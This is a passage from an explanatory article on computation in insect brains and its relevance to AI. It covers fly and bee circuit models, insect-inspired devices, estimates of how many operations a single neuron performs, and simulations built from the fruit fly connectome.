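The best versions of the fly hash also use ordinary machine learning to improve on the fly's design. The original method can't learn from data, because its connections are random. In *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search*, Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues (2020) trained the connections instead and beat earlier published results for various hashing methods. *Approximate Vector Set Search Inspired by Fly Olfactory Neural System* (2024) uses the trained version in a search system because it preserves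 similarity roughly twice as well as the random one.

### A compass that adds up a journey

Many insects wander in search of food and then go straight home. They can do this without landmarks by path integration, which means keeping a running estimate of where they are relative to the nest. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes a model of path integration in bees that Thomas Stone and colleagues published in 2017. The model closely follows the anatomy of the central complex.

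On each side of a bee's brain, eight groups of cells have preferred directions 45° apart. Each group's activity follows the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the bee's heading, so it is highest when she flies in that direction and lowest when she flies the opposite way. Around the ring of eight, the activity forms a sine wave whose peak marks her heading. Other cells keep a running total for each direction by adding up this activity multiplied by her speed. If she flies a distance *L* at heading *h*, the total for direction *d* changes by *L* × cos(*h* − *d*).

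Suppose a bee flies 100 m north, then 60 m east, then 20 m south. The table shows what each leg adds to each total, rounded to the nearest meter, so some rows are off by 1 m.

| Preferred direction | 100 m north | 60 m east | 20 m south | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 0 | −20 | 80 |
| Northeast | 71 | 42 | −14 | 99 |
| East | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Southeast | −71 | 42 | 14 | −14 |
| South | −100 | 0 | 20 | −80 |
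| Southwest | −71 | −42 | 14 | −99 |
| West | 0 | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| Northwest | 71 | −42 | −14 | 14 |

The totals also form a sine wave. Its height is 100, and its peak lies 37° east of north, between the north and northeast cells. That is exactly where the bee is: 80 m north and 60 m east of the nest, or 100 m away in a straight line. To go home, she turns until her heading points the opposite way from the peak, and every meter she flies shrinks all eight totals. They reach zero as she arrives. (Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so a real circuit has to store these numbers as activity above or below some resting level.)

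The bee could use the same totals to take shortcuts. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (Le Moël, Stone and colleagues, 2019) adds a memory to the model that stores a copy of the totals when the bee finds food. Suppose she remembers one patch of flowers 80 m north and 60 m east of the nest, and another 80 m north and 40 m west. If she is at the eastern patch and subtracts its totals from those of the western patch, she gets a direct route between them, 100 m due west, that she has never flown. These additions are hypothetical, although they fit what is known about the neurons.

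The algorithm in this elegant circuit is no more efficient than the one engineers already use. Sailors did the same sum on paper for centuries, and a program needs only two running totals, one for north and one for east. The bee's extra cells mostly protect her from noise. If each cell's total has a random error of the same size, combining all eight halves the error in her position, compared with using one cell for north and one for east.

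Path integration also goes wrong on long trips, whether in a bee or a robot. If the bee's compass shifts by 5° between the flight out and the flight back, she misses a nest 100 m away by almost 9 m. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* explains that insects can estimate how far they have traveled from the motion of the scenery across their eyes, but this estimate is imperfect too, because nearby bushes seem to move faster than distant trees. Insects therefore also steer by familiar views. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* (Sun, Yue and Mangan, 2020) shows how the central complex and the mushroom body might combine the two kinds of guidance.

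### Clever behavior from very few units

Some models reproduce much more complex behavior with tiny networks. The smallest mentioned so far, Vasas and Chittka's counting network, has four simulated neurons.

The network responds to changes in brightness. As a bee flies over a card, a "brightness" neuron fires each time she crosses between a shape and the background. It strongly excites a "recent change" neuron, which jumps to nearly its maximum, and weakly excites a "tally" neuron, which rises a little at each crossing. Both signals fade with time. An "evaluation" neuron subtracts the tally from the recent-change signal, so its output drops as the bee passes more shapes. For a bee that has learned to choose two shapes over four, the rule is to leave if the output falls below about 0.8 and to land if she finishes scanning the card before that happens. The network also reliably chose a blank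 card over one with two shapes, which the real bees had failed to do.

The four-neuron model leaves out much of what the bee has to do. She has to pass over each shape once, from 1–2 cm away, and some other part of her brain has to steer that flight and remember which shapes she has visited. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, found that bumblebees inspect shapes one by one. But nobody had recorded the flight paths in the experiment on zero, so Vasas and Chittka assumed an ideal path. They also set the connections by hand, as *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* points out, which leaves open how an animal would learn them.

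That work uses one neuron rather than four, but the neuron is more capable, adding up its inputs over time and sending out pulses. Real neurons can be capable too, and a single motion-detecting cell in a fly seems able to multiply two signals. Vasas and Chittka expect that a real bee uses more than four neurons, perhaps tens, which its brain could easily spare.

*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* models how bees learn "same" and "different" with a similar shortcut. Kenyon cells respond less to something the animal has just met, and recordings from honeybees show a drop of up to 50%. In the model, a picture that the bee saw at the maze entrance gets 70% of the normal response when she sees it again in one of the arms. A few inhibitory cells have such a high threshold that only the full response to a new picture activates them, and they then hold the bee back from entering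 the arm. If the sugar is in the matching arm, training strengthens this inhibition, and the bee turns away from new pictures. If it is in the other arm, training weakens the inhibition, and she tends to choose new pictures. The inhibitory cells respond to the total activity of the Kenyon cells, regardless of which ones are active, so the rule also works for pictures the bee has never seen.

The simplest version of the model has five units and the full version has 5,158. Across 360 simulated bees per task, both matched the learning curves of real honeybees fairly well, including their slow improvement over 60 trials. But the model assumes that the bee can already recognize the pictures, and it represents each one as activity in a separate group of eight input cells. It also learns something closer to "new" and "not new" than to a general concept of sameness. Nor does it fit the biology perfectly,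 because the weaker response of the Kenyon cells lasts for several minutes in recordings, far longer than the bee's five-second memory for the sample.

A model of bees recognizing patterns in flight is the best example of how much a small headline number can leave out. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) simulates a bee that scans a picture from left to right in five overlapping snapshots. Signals pass from 5,625 light receptors to 625 cells, then 250, then 50 in the lobula, a late stage of the insect visual system, and finally to a simple mushroom body with one output neuron. Before learning any task, the network adjusted itself to 50,000 image patches from 100 photos of flowers and natural scenes.

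The simulated bees then learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. They were right at least 96% of the time if they scanned just the lower half of the pattern, as real bees do, but only about 60% of the time if they didn't move. Scanning the whole pattern was hardly better than not moving. The comparison supports the idea that movement makes the problem easier. Simulated bees with random, untrained wiring in their visual system couldn't solve the task.

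The model still told human faces apart at better than chance when its lobula had only 36 cells. Results like this are behind the "staggeringly small" neuron numbers in the University of Sheffield's press release, but those 36 cells are only one narrow layer. They require 180 cells in the layer before them, each of which can receive input from all 625 cells in the layer before that, so there are 112,500 adjustable connections before the lobula. With 16 lobula cells, the model could still distinguish simple patterns but not faces. Even the full model failed on patterns that differed only in how bars were arranged across four quadrants, which real bees can learn.

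### Copies in machines

Engineers have built working devices from these ideas. The gas sensor in *A Drosophila-inspired intelligent olfactory biomimetic sensing system for gas recognition* is nearly a direct copy of the fly's smell circuit. It expands 16 sensor readings to 640 simulated Kenyon cells, each of which samples about 10% of the inputs, and keeps only the 32 most active. Both the fortyfold expansion and the 5% of cells kept match the fly.

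One impressive copy is a 56-gram drone that Tom van Dijk and colleagues described in 2024. It could fly routes of up to 100 m and find its way back using less than 20 bytes of memory per meter, or under 2 kilobytes for a 100 m route. On the way out, it stored a few highly compressed panoramic pictures and the distances and directions between them. On the way back, it relied mostly on path integration, and when it got near the place where it had taken a picture, it used the picture to correct the accumulated error. The saving comes from the strategy rather than special hardware, but part of it comes from doing a simpler task. The drone stores a route it has already flown rather than a detailed map, so it can't use its memory to plan a path through rooms it hasn't visited or tell its owner where the doors are.

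In another well-known result, Mathias Lechner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network of 19 artificial neurons and 253 synapses could keep a car in its lane. They based its wiring pattern on the roundworm *C. elegans*, not on an insect. A conventional image-processing network first reduced the camera picture to 32 features for these neurons, and the whole system had about 75,000 adjustable parameters. Many driving networks have millions, so the gain is perhaps a hundredfold in parameters on this task, much less than "19 neurons" suggests. Lane keeping is also one of the easier parts of driving.

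A more recent network became less accurate as the task got harder. In *The Neural Division of Labor*, Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026) split the later layers of an image classifier into separate groups of units, one for each category, a design partly modeled on insect smell circuits. The network scored 98.2% on handwritten digits with about 272,000 parameters, compared with 460,000 for the same design without the split. On pictures of clothing, a somewhat larger version scored nearly 92%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos of animals and vehicles, it scored about 66%, while ordinary image networks passed 95% years ago. Its early layers are conventional, and Bazhenov and colleagues trained it by conventional means before converting it to units that send pulses like neurons. An earlier network in their comparison was smaller and slightly more accurate on the digits, scoring 98.4%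 with about 80,000 parameters.

Companies and universities make broader claims. The University of Sheffield says its model of bee vision could lead to robots that gather information by moving instead of relying on huge networks. The study behind that model lists Opteran among its authors' affiliations. Opteran says its navigation tools are more efficient than deep learning, but this is a company's description of its own product. Testing the claim would require running both approaches on the same drone, with the same sensors and flights, and measuring operations and failures. Van Dijk's drone makes the claim believable for following a route. The bee vision study doesn't support it, because it reports the model's accuracy but doesn't compare its operation count with a conventional network's.

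### Do the savings carry over to other tasks?

Most of the savings in these examples have causes that don't transfer well to AI. Vasas and Chittka's network, for instance, depends on the bee's scanning flight, which a program can't copy from a still photo. The network also judges each card separately against a threshold, so, as Vasas and Chittka point out, it could choose the lowest or highest of three numbers but not the middle one. They predict that bees can't do it either. Adding that ability would take more circuitry, as would each further ability.

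The fly's sparse code is the most widely applicable idea, since any learner benefits when a new memory doesn't damage old ones. Artificial networks often have that problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Bazhenov and colleagues found that their separate groups of units protected against it when the network learned tasks one after another. But groups that share nothing can't learn from each other. For example, learning about vinegar doesn't teach a fly anything about electric shocks in general. Large AI models are useful in large part because training on one subject improves their performance on others, which they achieve by using the same weights for many things.

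AI developers already use another form of sparsity. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the mixture-of-experts model described earlier, uses just under 4% of its parameters at a time, close to the fly's 5%. The resemblance is loose, and Kimi's method saves more computation. A program that copies the fly has to add up the inputs of all 2,000 Kenyon cells before it can silence 1,900 of them. Kimi selects which parts of its network to run before running them, so it skips the arithmetic for the rest.

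## How much computation does a single neuron perform?

The programs that copy the fly's smell circuit and the bee's compass treat each nerve cell as a point neuron, a unit that adds up its inputs and has no branches. Real neurons may do far more. Estimates for one cell from a rat's brain range from a few thousand to ten billion operations per second, depending on the model. How efficient a bee's algorithms look depends on where insect neurons fall in that range, but nearly all the evidence for the high figures comes from mammals.

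### What dendrites add

A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, the branches that extend from its cell body. A signal that arrives at a synapse opens channels in the dendrite and changes the voltage there. This change weakens and slows down as it spreads toward the cell body. When the combined voltage passes a threshold, most neurons fire a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels to other cells.

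A point neuron would be a good description if the branches only carried voltages to the cell body, but some of their channels respond to the voltage around them. The best-known is the NMDA receptor, which lets current in only if a signal has arrived and the local voltage is already high. Several synapses that are active together can therefore have much more effect if they are close together than if they are scattered over the tree.

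Suppose a neuron has inputs A and B on one branch and C and D on another. Each branch responds only if both of its inputs are active, and the neuron fires if either branch responds. It then fires for A with B and for C with D, but not for A with C or B with D. No point neuron can do this. If its inputs have weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and it fires when the total reaches a threshold *T*, then firing for the first two pairs requires *a* + *b* ≥ *T* and *c* + *d* ≥ *T*, so the four weights must add up to at least 2*T*. Not firing for the other two pairs requires *a* + *c* < *T* and *b* + *d* < *T*, so the same weights must add up to less than 2*T*. Three point neurons could produce the same responses, with one for each branch and one for the cell body.

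Pyramidal neurons, the main type of cell in the outer layer (cortex) of a mammal's brain, have dozens of branches. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal neuron's output takes at least two layers of simple units. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes branches in some human cells that respond to either of two input pathways alone but not to both together. A point neuron can't do this either.

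In theory, there is no limit to how much of a network's computation could move into individual neurons. In *On the trade-off between single-neuron complexity and network size*, Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2012) proved that any loop-free network of spiking neurons has an exact two-layer equivalent with only twice as many neurons as the original has outputs, if the new neurons can be as complicated as necessary. Two such neurons could replace a network of a million neurons with a single output. Real neurons surely can't be that complicated, and researchers have tried to find their limit.

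### A deep network that imitates one rat cell

The best-known attempt to find that limit is *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), by Beniaguev, Segev and London. They started from a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat. The simulation tracks the voltage along the cell's branches, with 12 ion channels in each segment. They sent random spikes to synapses spread over all the branches and recorded the simulated cell's response. Then they trained artificial networks to predict, from the incoming spikes alone, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond and what the voltage in its cell body would be.

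To check the method, they first imitated a point neuron with 100 synapses, which took a network with only one hidden unit. The rat cell was much harder to imitate, and even deep and wide ordinary networks failed. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters to each moment of the recent past. It had seven layers of 128 units. Its score (AUC) was 0.991, which means that, given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, the network assigns a higher spike probability to the first 99.1% of the time.

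The journal *Neuron* published the study in 2021. That version, reprinted in Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers. Seven layers of 128 units make 896. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) rounded this to 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron, and *In the Spotlight*, from the team's own research center, ELSC, gives 600 to 900.

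When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation and left only faster ones that don't depend on local voltage, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell just as well (0.991 again). The simplified cell still had its full tree of branches and its other channels, so most of the depth needed to imitate the full cell came from this one type of receptor. Removing it also changed which synapses mattered. The smaller network gave almost no weight to inputs to the cell's farthest branches, which the larger network had weighted considerably.

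Beniaguev and colleagues point out that only the first layer of their network corresponds to synapses, which change as the rat learns. The weights in the deeper layers are fixed because they describe how this kind of cell works. Those layers add to the cell's computation but don't store anything the rat has learned, so the result doesn't show that one neuron can learn as much as a network of 1,000 units.

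### Where the ten billion comes from

The network has about 9.2 million parameters and must run once per millisecond to predict the cell's behavior. If a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation, simulating one neuron takes 9.2 million × 1,000 = 9.2 billion operations per second, or about 10 billion.

In the forum post *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, St Jules (2021) inferred that comparisons with artificial networks would probably underestimate the computational power of animal brains unless they took the study's result into account.

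Human neurons are even harder to imitate. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) compared simulated rat and human cells. The team trained the same three-layer network on each of 24 cells and converted its errors into a complexity index, which is 0 if the network scores 0.999 and 1 if it scores 0.9. Their Hugging Face page for the trained networks, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists values from 0.19 to 0.25 for the 12 rat cells and from 0.31 to 0.43 for the 12 human ones.

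The gap looks smaller in terms of errors. The network ranks a silent millisecond above one with a spike about 0.3% of the time in a typical rat cell and about 0.6% in a typical human cell. Twice the error also doesn't mean twice the computation, because the index measures how badly a fixed network does, not how large a network would have to be to do well.

Studies also disagree about whether human neurons produce more NMDA spikes (strong local responses in a branch) than rodent neurons. In the simulations that Shapira and colleagues review, a human cell could produce about 25 at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. But Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that human neurons generate fewer than rodent neurons, apparently because human dendrites are wider. A simulated cell is only as complicated as the mechanisms its builders include, so such experiments also affect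 estimates of how large a network is needed to imitate a neuron.

### Much cheaper imitations of the same cell

The ten billion figure depends as much on the imitating network as on the neuron. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) trained other kinds of model to imitate the same simulated rat cell, including its NMDA receptors. Their best model needed a few thousand parameters, compared with around 10 million, by their count, for the original network.

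The large network has no memory, so to predict the next millisecond it has to reprocess the recent history of all 1,278 inputs. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead keeps about 15 or 20 running values and updates them as spikes come in, much as the model of the bee's compass keeps running totals rather than storing the whole flight.

In the most economical version, the model first adds up the signals from neighboring synapses, which gives one sum for each of 45 artificial branches. A small network with one hidden layer then combines the 45 sums with the current memory values and proposes new ones. Each memory value moves part of the way toward its proposal. The rule is roughly

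new value = *k* × old value + (1 − *k*) × proposal, where *k* = e^(−1/τ)

and τ is the value's own time scale in milliseconds. A value with a τ of 25 keeps about 96% of itself from one millisecond to the next, so it fades over tens of milliseconds. Finally, the model reads the chance of a spike off the memory values.

The table gives the cost of each imitation, counting one operation per parameter per millisecond. (The ELM models need somewhat more than this, because the signal at each synapse also has to fade.)

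| Model of the same rat cell | Parameters | Operations per second | Score for predicting spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 9.2 million | 9.2 billion | 0.991 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 266 million | about 0.991 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 53 million | at least 0.991 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 8.1 million | at least 0.991 |
| Smallest ELM neuron with branches | 5,329 | 5.3 million | 0.9915 |
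| Point neuron | 1,280 | 1.3 million | 0.912 |

The estimate falls by a factor of about 1,700 from the top row to the smallest ELM neuron, with no loss of accuracy. That model has only about four times as many parameters as the point neuron. More than half of them (45 × 65 = 2,925) are weights on individual synapses, which any model needs. The other 2,400 or so account for everything else the rat neuron's branches do.

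The small models are given information about which synapses are neighbors, and they perform worse if the order is shuffled. That seems fair, since a real neuron's shape provides the same information. A more serious objection concerns the score. If a cell fires once a second, only one millisecond in 1,000 contains a spike, and a model that scores 0.991 still assigns about nine silent milliseconds per second a higher chance of a spike than the one that contains it. Many of those are probably right next to the spike. Still, 0.991 is the score that Beniaguev's team reached, not a natural boundary between good and bad imitations.

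### How much of the detail does a brain use?

Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because their search might have missed a smaller one. Spieler and colleagues then found one. But even the size of the smallest perfect imitation would be only an upper bound on the useful work the neuron does. An electrical simulation of a pocket calculator might take billions of operations to reproduce a single addition, but the calculator has still done only one addition. The random spikes in these experiments also bring out everything the cell can do, whether or not the rat ever needs it. ELSC leaves it to future work to find out which of these capabilities the brain uses.

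How much computation a neuron performs depends partly on how precisely the brain uses the timing of spikes. In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) simulated a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, with the kind of input it might get while an animal runs around a circular track. Two layers of simple units explained 96% of the variation in the voltage of the cell body, and more elaborate models explained only a percentage point or two more.

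The remaining error came mostly from fast spikes in the branches, which depend on sodium channels. When the team blocked those channels, a model hardly more complex than a point neuron, which added up all the inputs and passed the total through one fixed curve, did nearly as well as anything more complicated. The fast spikes were much harder to predict, and they strongly affected exactly when the cell fired. The usual score is dominated by milliseconds when the cell is silent, so it didn't detect this effect. Much of the detail in the branches therefore matters if other neurons respond to timing within a millisecond or two. If they respond to how often the cell fires over a few tens of milliseconds, a model can leave out most of that detail and also run less often.

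The estimate can go lower still, because a point neuron only has to compute when a spike arrives. If each of 1,278 inputs fires about three times a second, roughly the rate in Beniaguev's test of the point neuron, the cell performs around 4,000 additions per second. This is the bottom of the range, more than two million times smaller than ten billion.

All these figures could be too low, because they cover how a cell turns inputs into outputs but not the computation needed to change its synapses as the animal learns. Beniaguev's thesis suggests that learning may not take much extra computation. It showed that a point neuron could learn to give precisely timed responses with a very simple rule, once it had several contacts from each input cell and branches that delayed and smoothed the signals.

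Complicated neurons may also do more per operation than simple ones. Spieler and colleagues built a task in which a model must add two spoken digits encoded as spikes. An ELM neuron with 67,000 parameters did well, while a network of 500 point neurons with 51,000 parameters did badly at every time resolution tested. This is evidence that memory inside the unit helps with problems that unfold over time. But the ELM neuron for this task had 100 memory values, several times more than were needed to model the rat cell, so it is more like a small network than a model of one cell.

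*The Secret of Human Intelligence*, a Hebrew University of Jerusalem press release on the human neurons, suggests that such findings could inspire AI built from units that are themselves deep networks. On an ordinary chip, a deep unit takes as many operations as the small network inside it, so this would save computation only if far fewer units were needed. Testing that requires changing the complexity of the units while keeping the wiring the same. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of ELM neurons that allow this.

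### How a fly neuron multiplies

Insect neurons have far fewer synapses than the large cells in these studies. A fly neuron has a few hundred on average, according to connectome counts, and AI Impacts estimates that a bee neuron has about 1,000. The models of human pyramidal neurons that Shapira and colleagues review have 10,000 to 30,000. Even if an insect synapse performs as much computation as a human one, the average insect neuron performs far less than these human neurons.

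The best-understood example is T4, a small cell in the fly's visual system that responds to bright edges moving in one direction. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) explains that a single light receptor gives the same signal whichever way an edge crosses it, so the brain has to compare neighboring points over time to detect direction. In the classic model, which Hassenstein and Reichardt based on experiments with beetles, a detector delays the signal from one point and multiplies it by the signal from the next. An edge moving the right way reaches the delayed point first, so the two signals arrive together and their product is large.

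For decades nobody knew how a neuron could multiply. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, found the mechanism by recording from T4 cells in living flies. In the dark, an input cell called Mi9 constantly releases glutamate, which opens channels in T4's membrane. The open channels make T4 leaky, so incoming current has little effect on its voltage. A bright edge moving in T4's preferred direction reaches Mi9's part of the scene first. Mi9 then releases less glutamate, the channels close, and T4's electrical resistance rises to about 147% of its starting value. When the edge reaches the next point, other cells excite T4. Voltage is current times resistance, so this excitation now has a larger effect.

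The voltage is an average of the levels toward which the different channels pull the cell, weighted by how open each type is. As an invented example, suppose the ordinary leak and the glutamate channels each have strength 1 and pull toward 0 millivolts, while the exciting channels have strength 0.5 when open and pull toward 60 millivolts. Opening the exciting channels alone gives 0.5 × 60 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 12 millivolts. Closing the glutamate channels alone gives 0. Doing both gives 0.5 × 60 / (1 + 0.5) = 20 millivolts, which is more than the sum of the separate effects.

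The multiplication affects how the fly sees and responds to motion. When the team removed the glutamate channel from T4 cells, the cells became less selective for direction. They gave 90% of their full response to an edge moving 60° away from their preferred direction, compared with 73% in normal flies. Flies without the channel in both T4 cells and closely related cells turned too sharply in response to moving bright edges.

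Groschner's team reproduced T4's responses with a model that has no branches. The model takes input from five types of cell, with two adjustable numbers for each, and computes the weighted average above. That takes perhaps 30 operations per millisecond, or 30,000 per second, about 300,000 times fewer than for the rat cell. The comparison is not quite fair, because the T4 model only had to match average responses to a few moving edges, while the rat cell's model had to match every spike in a random stream. But T4 also has almost no NMDA receptors, which are the main source of the rat cell's complexity. In this circuit, an elaborate arrangement of cells, channels and timing carries out something close to one multiplication.

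### Independent branches in two other fly cells

The fly neuron CT1 is also better counted as many units than as one. Each side of the brain has a single CT1 cell, which reaches into all of the roughly 700 columns that process the fly's view, in two separate regions. In 2019 Matthias Meier and Alexander Borst measured activity in its terminals while flies watched moving patterns. Neighboring terminals responded to different small parts of the scene, as if each were a separate neuron. Their simulations suggested that this degree of separation is close to the physical limit for a single cell.

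CT1 therefore does the work of perhaps 1,400 small neurons. Replacing both CT1 cells with 1,400 units each would add only 2% to the 139,255 neurons in the female fly's brain, so a rare case like this hardly affects the total. Neurons with only, say, five or ten independent parts would affect it much more if they were common.

Independent branches don't necessarily add computation, either. Dan, Hopp and colleagues (2018), in *Non-uniform weighting of local motion inputs underlies dendritic computation*, studied the blowfly's VS cells, large neurons that combine motion signals from across the scene and have about 450 small branches each. In their model, a signal in one branch has little effect on the others. Branches also differ by up to about 20% in how strongly they affect the output. Including these differences brought the model closer to recordings, reducing the mismatch for one cell from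 0.41 to 0.29.

The VS cell mostly computes a weighted average of its inputs, though, and a point neuron can do that by including the differences between branches in its weights. Independent branches add computation only if each does more than pass on a sum, or if it sends out its own signal, as CT1's terminals do. The VS cells may do a little more than average their inputs, because the model improved again when each branch ignored its weakest responses. That would make the cell a two-layer network with one simple unit per branch, far short of seven layers.

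### What nobody has measured in insects

This evidence suggests that a typical insect neuron performs between a few thousand and a few million operations per second. A point neuron with 750 synapses, as in the male fly, needs about 2,000 additions per second if each input fires three times a second, or 750,000 operations per second if the program updates every synapse each millisecond. Multiplying the higher figure by four, as the rat cell's branches required, gives 3 million. Any total for a whole bee brain is uncertain by the same factor of a thousand.

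The evidence is thin, however. All 24 cells in Aizenbud's comparison are from rats or humans, and no insect neuron seems to have an equivalent score. The well-studied insect cells are mostly in the visual system of flies and are not a random sample. VS cells are unusually large, and researchers chose T4 because theory had already predicted what a motion detector should do. Borst and colleagues note that most cells in the fly's visual system are small, which long made electrical recording difficult and left the functions of many to guesswork.

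It is also unclear how many insect neurons have branches that amplify signals, as the rat's do. The VS model assumed no such amplification. Models that reproduce the bee's behavior treat the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body, the cells that matter most for her learning, as simple adders. This shows that adders could be enough for those tasks, but the real cells may do more. Simulating a whole fly brain with point neurons indirectly tests whether the branches can be ignored, because the simulation should give wrong results wherever they matter.

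## What does the complete wiring diagram of a fly show?

Researchers now have connectomes of a fruit fly larva's brain, an adult female's brain, and an adult male's brain and nerve cord. Simulating a brain from its connectome tests whether point neurons are good enough, while using the connectome as the design for an artificial network tests whether evolved wiring is worth copying.

### From a brain to a map

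*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Patrick Mineault, 2026) explains how researchers make a connectome. They stain the nervous system with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. A computer-vision program follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. These corrections took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. Other programs find the synapses and predict which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, which largely determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits the cells it connects to.

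The 2023 map of a larva only a few hours old has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. The FlyWire project published the female map, which has 139,255 neurons, in 2024. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), published in *Cell* in September 2026, describes the male map. That map has about 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections of about five synapses each. The average neuron therefore sends signals to about 150 others, fewer than one in a thousand of the neurons in the map.

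The number of synapses in a connection is only a rough guide to its strength. A connectome doesn't give the current that flows through each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, or the properties that determine how easily a neuron fires. The images also don't reveal gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. Nor does the map record neuropeptides and other chemicals that can spread beyond the synapse and change how a whole circuit behaves. Anyone who simulates a fly brain has to guess these things, measure them separately or leave them out.

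### A brain of identical neurons

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the 127,400 neurons in an earlier version of the female map as point neurons with identical properties. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts (mV) and fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV. Otherwise, its voltage drifts back toward rest over about 20 milliseconds. An incoming spike pushes the voltage up if the sending neuron is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory. The size of the push is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses in the connection, and its effect fades within several milliseconds.

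By these rules, a spike through one synapse raises a neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 mV, because the input has mostly faded by the time the slower voltage responds. A resting neuron's voltage must rise by 7 mV for it to fire, which takes spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. One spike through a connection of 100 synapses would raise the voltage by only 4.3 mV, but a second spike 5 milliseconds later would make the neuron fire.

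The team fitted only one number, the 0.275 mV. They chose it so that activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the feeding tube), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the map or from earlier measurements and models, and the simulated brain did not learn.

The team then activated groups of neurons in the model and compared the effects with those in real flies. In the largest test, they activated each of 106 cell types in the feeding region of the brain, and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis. Ten of them did, as did four of the other 95. The model was therefore correct for 95% of the types, but always predicting no movement would have been correct for 87%. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct,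 or 84% if this test is excluded.

Two of the successful predictions are especially impressive. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e made food attractive. The model predicted that they would instead suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both parts. In another circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Despite these similar numbers, the model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the neuron. Both predictions depended on the whole network around the neurons rather than on single connections.

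The results depended on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation that used the real connection strengths, but in only one out of 100 when the team shuffled those strengths at random. The results also depended on which connections excite and which inhibit. The team had assumed that the neurotransmitter glutamate inhibits. When they assumed that it excites, the model wrongly predicted proboscis movement for 16% of the cell types that don't cause it, up from 1%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

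The errors that the team could explain mostly involved inhibition and chemistry. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that nothing excites has no effect. The model therefore missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to cause feeding by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. It also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which probably works through neuropeptides.

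Point neurons therefore did well, and nothing in the study suggests that the branches of fly neurons caused the errors. But the test was fairly easy for point neurons, because whether a cell can make the proboscis move depends mainly on whether a strong enough path leads from one to the other, and a brain full of complicated neurons could have the same paths. Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's absolute firing rates and warn that its precise timing may be wrong. Timing is where branches seemed to matter most in the rat cell described earlier. The study also didn't test learning.

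If point neurons are good enough, simulating a fly's nervous system takes little computing power. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) is a hobbyist's account of a simulated fly that drives a small walking machine. Its program uses Shiu's parameters and updates all 166,700 neurons of the male map 10,000 times per simulated second. On one gaming graphics card, it runs about 1.5 times faster than real time.

### Learning the missing numbers from a task

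Detecting motion depends on timing, so a model of the fly's visual system has to represent timing more accurately than Shiu's model does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used training to get the timing right. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections. It repeats the same circuit 721 times across the field of view, much as the real eye does, and neurons of the same type share the same properties. Training therefore has to find only 734 numbers: a response speed and a resting voltage for each type, and the strength of one synapse for each pair of connected types.

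The team set these numbers by training the network to estimate the direction and speed of motion in video clips, without using any recordings from neurons. They trained 50 copies from different starting points, then compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. Together, these copies correctly predicted whether a cell responds mainly to brightening or to darkening for all 32 cell types where researchers already knew the answer. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to particular directions of motion and that the cells feeding into them don't.

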